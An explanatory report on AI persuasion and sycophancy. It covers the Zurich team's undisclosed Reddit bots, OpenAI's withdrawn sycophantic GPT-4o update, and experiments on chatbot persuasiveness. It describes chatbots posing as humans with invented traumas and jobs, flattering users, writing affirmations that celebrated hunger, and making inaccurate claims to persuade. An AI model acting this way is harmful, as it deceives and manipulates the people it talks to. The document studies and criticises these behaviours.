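Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed chatbots on people who did not know about the experiment. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even in part, they award it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

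The team described its method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o the team had trained on past comments that won deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it was posted.

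The bots often posed as people with particular identities or experiences. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025), the forum's moderators listed a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found a first-person claim to some identity or experience in 43 per cent of them. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had reviewed each comment to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently did not count invented trauma as harm.

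| Type of reply | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members. Using personal data made no detectable difference, which matches most research on tailored messages. Of the three kinds of reply, those from the model trained on the forum's successful comments were the least persuasive. Persuasion apparently doesn't depend on sounding like a regular member, though the other replies also came from a wider mix of models.

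### How much the deltas prove

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the study. The team randomised the three kinds of AI reply but had no randomised human group. Its human baseline was every direct reply that members had written, including hasty ones, while each bot comment was the best of 16 candidates. In the draft paper, the team partly addresses this by comparing the bots with members who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of these experts.

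Missing data are a bigger problem. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate among the remaining posts is too high. The draft does not say whether the human baseline also leaves out deleted posts. The Decoder reported totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, or about 8 per cent. That count may include follow-up replies, which would lower the rate. The true rate for first replies could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 18 per cent, though even 8 per cent would be well above the human rate.

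It is also unclear how much opinion change a delta represents. People come to r/changemyview willing to reconsider, and they can award a delta for one good point while still disagreeing overall. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. The results therefore cannot be compared with the percentage-point effects found in experiments on campaign adverts, and they provide little evidence about voters who never asked for an argument.

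The experiment is better evidence about detection. According to the draft, no forum member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. A Reddit spokesperson, however, told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward. The moderators' post supports this, since only 13 of the 34 accounts were still active at that point. But Reddit had removed the others as suspicious without knowing that they belonged to an experiment, and by then they had been arguing with its users for months.

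### The ethics dispute

The team had applied for ethical review in April 2024, describing research on whether AI could reduce polarisation. The university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding and the team did not follow it. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

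The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, 404 Media published the instructions for the model that profiled users, which included the false claim that those users had given informed consent.

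The researchers argued that announcing the bots would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. That method can be used to compare a model's arguments with human ones, but not to test whether people on a live forum would notice a bot, so the moderators went too far in saying that the experiment had taught nothing new. Even if secrecy was necessary, no bot had to pose as a rape victim. Bots that argued without claiming a life story would have tested the same models with much less deception.

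The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Then Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, stopped using the data and decided not to publish. As a result, the best-known field test of AI persuasion exists only as a short draft that was never peer-reviewed, and other scientists cannot check its delta counts against the full data.

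### False identities and false numbers

A chatbot that passes as human can deceive people about who is speaking and how many people agree, regardless of how good its arguments are.

One of the Zurich bots, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, invented a job at a domestic violence shelter and said it had seen first-hand how talk of "men vs women" hurt the most vulnerable. Readers can check a statistic or an argument, but they have to take a stranger's experience at work on trust. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to personal experience in 65 per cent of the bots' comments, whereas most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. It is unknown how many deltas the invented experiences earned, because the Zurich team did not vary them at random.

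We can learn even less from the experiment about how chatbots might make a view look more popular than it is. The 34 accounts almost always posted alone, with 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 discussions, so the team tested one stranger arguing with another. A campaign would more likely send 30 accounts into the same discussion, or have them answer opinion surveys, and a single operator could now run all of them.

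Chatbots that pass as human can also lead people to doubt real humans. Each time a judge in San Diego picked GPT-4.5 as the human, the judge also labeled a real person as the machine. After the Zurich disclosure, Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, they may not believe a real shelter worker who posts there.

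## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT agree with almost anything its users told it. OpenAI was dealing with the problem on the same weekend that members of r/changemyview learned about the Zurich team's bots, which were built instead to argue people out of their opinions. The ChatGPT episode lasted less than a week, and it is unusually well documented because OpenAI withdrew the update and then explained how it had come to release it.

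### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company expected the change to be subtle and made no announcement.

Users soon noticed the sycophancy. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* described how ChatGPT "weirdly agreed with users on all kinds of prompts", including ideas that would normally call for some pushback. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells from Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

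By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, called this post "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and gave much more detail.

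According to OpenAI's second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested alone. One was a new reward signal, a score used in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, so their role is a well-informed guess.

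OpenAI also reported that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

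OpenAI's user trial was unlikely to catch the update's sycophancy. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, all of which favor a model that pleases users. The new training signal had also rewarded pleasing users, so the updated model was bound to do well in the trial.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. But the commercial pressure remained. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that summer, users complained that the new model was cold, and Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports that OpenAI agreed within a day to bring GPT-4o back.

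### How ratings turn into flattery

The standard account of how models become sycophantic goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper and an earlier one by Ethan Perez and colleagues with establishing that chatbots are systematically sycophantic. The sycophancy comes from post-training.

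Suppose a supporter of a tax on second homes asks a chatbot whether the tax will lower rents. The model drafts two replies. The flattering one says that it certainly will and praises her understanding of the housing market. The candid one says that the tax may free up some homes but that its effect on rents is uncertain. If 100 people who share her view compare the two, perhaps 60 will prefer the flattering reply.

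Developers collect many comparisons like this and train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. The comparisons don't identify agreement as the reason raters preferred a reply. The model learns whatever features tend to go with high ratings, then uses them to score replies to questions that no rater has seen, about diets and business plans as well as taxes.

The chatbot is then trained to produce more of the replies that the reward model scores highly. Repeating this can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. A vote of 60 to 40 for the flattering reply is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot at first writes flattering and candid replies equally often, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering one by 1.5, it will flatter 60 per cent of the time after one round, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. By then, the 40 people who preferred the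 candid reply have almost no influence on what the chatbot writes.

To prevent this, developers combine several reward signals, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. The scores below are invented.

| Score out of 10 (invented) | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and usefulness | 6 | 8 |
| User ratings | 9 | 5 |
| Combined, with user ratings counting for 20% | 6.6 | 7.4 |
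| Combined, with user ratings counting for 40% | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training favours the candid reply when user ratings carry less than a third of the weight, and the flattering reply when they carry more. A small increase from 30 to 35 per cent would therefore reverse which reply training favours. OpenAI's account of the April update fits this pattern, though the company did not publish its weights.

There is some direct evidence that post-training is the cause. A 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Nogueira and colleagues, measured sycophancy over several turns of conversation. It found that post-training of this kind increased sycophancy, while making the model larger reduced it.

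Sycophancy also depends on what information the chatbot has about the user. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened in general. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored people's political views more when they could correctly infer those views from the conversation.

### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

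Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, a wealth tax and vaccine safety. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user. It discussed each topic for five turns as a supporter, five as an opponent and five as someone undecided. A chatbot counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

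They ran the whole test twice, once with a user who kept asking for the chatbot's opinion and once with a user who only argued and never asked. The table shows the percentage of topics on which some of the best-known models were sycophantic.

| Model | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
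| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 |

Every model except Kimi K2 became more sycophantic when the user argued. When asked directly, nearly all the models supported settled science, such as the shape of the Earth, but some gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution when the user argued. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is therefore a poor way to predict how it will respond to a voter who already has opinions.

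The low scores of Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that developers can train a chatbot not to give in to users. Haiku may go too far, since it argued against the user's side on about a fifth of the topics in the arguing version.

These rates are probably higher than most people would encounter, because few voters argue as relentlessly as Claude Opus 4.6 did when instructed to press harder each turn. The paper's abstract also overstates the contrast by describing the rates as two to three times higher, when the median rose by a factor of about 1.6. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the tested models, but both scored at or above the median, so the company gained nothing from the comparison.

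Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured more broadly how often chatbots approve of what users have done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases. The forum's verdicts can be mistaken, but an adviser who sides with people in half of the quarrels where others blame them would not be much use. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

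Chatbots agree more readily with some users than with others. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb et al., 2026) ran about 150,000 simulated debates with four open-weight models and recorded how often each model accepted the user's argument. The models accepted progressive positions much more often. Even when a left-wing and a right-wing user argued for the same position, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. For example, both users might oppose a tax rise, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching.

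Repetition raised acceptance of both sides' arguments but did not close the gap. When the simulated users chose their own positions, acceptance of left-wing users' arguments rose from 48 to 82 per cent over five turns, and of radical right users' arguments from 9 to 19 per cent. Elbouanani and colleagues also found that the leaning depends on the training text, since further training on articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, largely removed it. They did not test the commercial chatbots that most people use.

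### What flattery does to opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how sycophancy affects political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with three experiments on 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, a second with a version told to question them, and a third with the unmodified chatbot. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and covering abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

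People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away with more extreme views and more certainty about them. They also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The disagreeable chatbot made people's views less extreme and made people less certain of them. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they thought it was unbiased but the disagreeable one was highly biased.

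The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts that supported the user's view and others offer only warm agreement. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, and the warmth accounted for most of the users' enjoyment.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels instead of politics. In their main experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Afterwards, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments with 1,605 people used imagined quarrels and found larger effects. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those whose chatbot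 had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour.

Warning labels seem unlikely to help. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

People also rated the endorsing chatbot 6 to 9 per cent higher on trust and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back to it. This is the "dependence" in the paper's title, a strong word for an intention stated after a single session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, provide longer-term evidence from five studies, including one that lasted three weeks, with 3,075 people. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached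 their closest relationships and that dealing with other people came to feel like more work.

### The comparison with no chatbot at all

Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots that endorsed with chatbots that disapproved, so part of the gap may be due to criticism making people doubt themselves. They did not include a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. To learn whether ordinary chatbots push people towards extremes, researchers need a comparison group that does not discuss the matter with a chatbot.

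*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 participants, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with an ordinary model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

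The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 SD. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the two sides would move apart. The more sycophantic model brought people together less but did not drive them apart.

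Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn to expect flattery and discount it, as people do with job references, while still picking up useful facts and the occasional counterargument. Two of their findings support this. The two sides came closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. Something similar may lie behind an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor, reported in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), that AI tends to draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion.

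These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rathje and colleagues made people more extreme using chatbots instructed to validate them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes. An ordinary, moderately agreeable chatbot probably does little to polarise its users, but a strongly sycophantic one can. The April update may have been closer to the strongly sycophantic kind, but OpenAI published no measurements that would show whether it was.

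Most of the 30 decisions were also economic puzzles on which people had no long-held position. A voter's view on abortion may be harder to move toward the middle than her guess about the stock market.

Whether chatbots will become more sycophantic depends partly on what users want. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have little reason to reduce a quality that people like. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and a comparison of 102 other models from 17 companies showed no rise in sycophancy over time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to gushing and found that trust did not keep rising with the amount of validation. People seem to want a chatbot that supports them without flattering them excessively.

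### Flattery and persuasion

A sycophantic chatbot is poorly suited to moving the public in one direction. A lobby fighting a tax on second homes gains nothing from a chatbot that tells the tax's supporters they are right. An owner who deliberately slants a chatbot also has to overcome its tendency to agree with users.

Sycophancy can still change a public debate without anyone planning it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined replies that people wrote online with ChatGPT's help. The help made their positions more partisan when they replied to someone from their own political camp and more moderate when they replied to an opponent. The partisan effect was larger overall, though the replies also became more civil. The study examined what people posted, and they may not have believed all of it. Sycophancy could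 also shift the average opinion if chatbots confirm one side's views more readily than the other's. Elbouanani and colleagues found such a difference in the models but had no human participants, so they could not test whether it changes people's opinions.

An agreeable chatbot can still change minds. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their views without a chatbot. When GPT-4o was instructed to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points in that direction on a scale from 0 to 10. With the opposite instructions, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. When it had no position to defend, it was sycophantic in 98 per cent of conversations, but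 the average opinion still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The worry for public opinion is that flattery might make chatbots more persuasive. A voter who trusts a chatbot because it agrees with her about most things may believe it when it tells her something new about a tax. Researchers have tested some of the steps in this process. Flattery raises trust, up to a point. People say they would return to a chatbot that endorses them, although Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were, if anything, less willing to reuse the more sycophantic model when their choice had real consequences.

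The evidence that flattery makes an argument more convincing is much weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that validation made critical information easier to accept, and found none. In the feminism study, people felt better about sycophantic conversations and rated them as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than those of other participants. That result is correlational and imprecise. So few conversations were free of sycophancy that the study cannot rule out an effect of about half a point in either direction, which would be a larger effect than GPT-4o had when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

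No study appears to have tested the last step, whether trust built up by flattery makes a chatbot more persuasive later. An experiment would need to give one group a flattering chatbot and another a neutral one for some weeks, then have both chatbots make the same case for or against the tax. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues was long enough for trust to build up, but it concerned close relationships, not political persuasion.

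## The UK experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the largest experiments on persuasive chatbots with the University of Oxford and several other universities. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the experiments, had earlier found with Helen Margetts that GPT-4's arguments were no more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader. His team studied first what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another, then whether chatbots can beat skilled human persuaders, and finally whether they can get people to act.

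### What makes a difference, and how much

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on British adults. The three experiments included 42,357 different people, some of whom were counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants.

Each participant talked to a chatbot by text about one political statement, and rated their agreement with it before and after. The statements came from a list of 707, balanced between left and right. The system prompt specified which side the model should argue and how. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved 9.4 points on average towards the chatbot's side.

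Chatbots were roughly 50% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes a study in which deep conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. The British experiments were much larger, and they found conversation more persuasive with both models.

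Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The table shows how much more persuasive each change made the chatbots, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change | Average effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A reward model choosing replies, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
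| A reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 |
| Personal data about the user | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The figure for computation is a prediction from a line fitted through all the models, which range from tiny ones to the largest of early 2025. The line fits well for open-weight models that the researchers post-trained in the same way. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among models that companies post-trained themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both thought to be much larger.

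In a direct test, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be equal in size. According to the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed in post-training, or whether it noticed the effect. The March version came out four weeks before the update that OpenAI had to withdraw for sycophancy, so that update cannot explain the result.

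Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, with no method adding more than one point. Some chatbots received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. Others also had nine personal details, such as age, party and trust in AI, and in some cases the researchers used these in training too. This largely settles the dispute over microtargeting that began with Cambridge Analytica, at least for chatbots. The benefit exists, but it is so small that experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand people could easily miss it. A campaign would gain about five times as much from telling its chatbot to stick to facts and evidence as from giving it personal data.

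### How the reward model chose replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, not which ones people would rate highly.

The researchers started with 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot had argued for a political position and the participant had rated their agreement with it before and after. They used these to train a copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict from any point in a conversation how much the participant's opinion would end up moving. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

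Suppose a voter tells the chatbot that she would support a tax on second homes if she thought it would lower rents. One draft reply gives figures from a town that tried such a tax, another tells the story of a young family, and a third asks what rent she pays. If the reward model predicts that these replies would leave her at 58, 55 and 52 points of agreement respectively, the chatbot sends the figures. It drafts and scores new replies after her next message. The chatbot learns nothing from this, so all of the gain comes from choosing among drafts it would have written anyway.

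The method helped weak models most. In the July 2025 preprint of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that it raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts are too similar for choosing among them to help much.

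No company can cut off someone who runs a small open-weight model at home, but copying the method would take some work. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's servers, so anyone avoiding OpenAI would have to build a substitute. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how much the person's opinion changed, and few people have such data. The UK AI Security Institute does not release its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

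The researchers also tried a more obvious approach, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The Zurich team had a similar result on Reddit, where the model trained on comments that had won deltas did worse than the others. A conversation may succeed because the person was ready to be persuaded, in which case imitating it would teach a model little about persuasion.

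### More claims, less accuracy

In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The most persuasive set told it to present facts and evidence. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less persuasive than the basic set, though people may respond less well to these techniques when a machine uses them.

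Hackenburg and colleagues think factual claims made the chatbots more persuasive. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false, a measure known as claim density. Despite the name, it is a total, so longer conversations usually score higher. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all the chatbot versions in the study, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness.

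Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of them and rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, instructed to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

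Other changes also made models more persuasive but less accurate. The reward model cut the open-weight models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was much more persuasive than its predecessor, was about 13 percentage points less accurate.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people, even though an invented figure can be more striking than a real one. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to make things up. It made slightly more false claims than when told to use information honestly, but was no more persuasive. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims probably arose because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of facts it can state reliably and continues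 with less reliable ones.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is therefore a tendency, and developers may be able to avoid it. For example, training on successful conversations made the open-weight models almost 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The exact percentages warrant some caution. Professional fact-checkers broadly agreed with the software's ratings, but they checked a sample of only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o.

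To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers looked for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data. The 500 conversations expected to work best moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Argyle (2025) judged that AI persuades effectively, "although not extraordinarily". Whether that is right depends on what AI is compared with, and the UK study did not include human persuaders.

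### The contest with human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 members of the public had 18,978 text conversations with either a chatbot or a person, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions and measured opinions on the same 0–100 scale as before. The chatbots ran on several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were all instructed to use information.

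The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was ordinary people from Prolific. For the second, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the top tenth. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy questions by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The best persuader among the tournament winners, debaters or canvassers could win £1,000.

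| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The chatbots were more persuasive in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant. Practice and selection clearly help people, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as the ordinary participants. But even the best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 points below the chatbots' average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human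 came from.

Coaching did surprisingly little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the chatbot that had beaten them. They could argue with the chatbot, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

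The contest may have suited the chatbots. Canvassers rely partly on reading faces and choosing a tone of voice, which they can't do when typing to a stranger. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to prevent people from using AI, and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker would have prepared paragraphs ready to paste. The result applies to live text conversations between strangers, and a chatbot might well be less persuasive than the same canvasser on a doorstep, or than a friend of the voter. But campaigning by text message is already common, and the lobby in the earlier example would be hiring people to write posts and messages, which the chatbots did better.

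### Is it the number of claims?

The chatbots began replying almost at once and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took a minute and a half and wrote 54. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

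The researchers attribute this to claim density. A chatbot at full speed made about 37 claims per conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. People who talked to a slowed chatbot found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but those ratings fell only about half as much. When the researchers compared 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost all the differences in persuasiveness between the groups. The chatbots' advantage over the humans disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

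This is good evidence that quantity matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is what persuades people. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and slowing down a chatbot changes how many claims it makes, how much it writes and how fast it writes. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence that claims matter more than length, but people who receive fewer and slower messages also have more time to think of objections.

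The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a total of only four or five per conversation. The slowed chatbots made about 12 but were no more persuasive. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the chatbots should have been more persuasive. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, with the slowed chatbots included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than chatbots, although the interval just includes zero. The debaters may therefore have made each claim more persuasive by choosing or timing it better.

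It also makes the coaching's failure less surprising. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims should add about half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect. To match a chatbot by claims alone, a debater would need to make about twelve times as many as before the coaching, which would require typing faster than anyone can.

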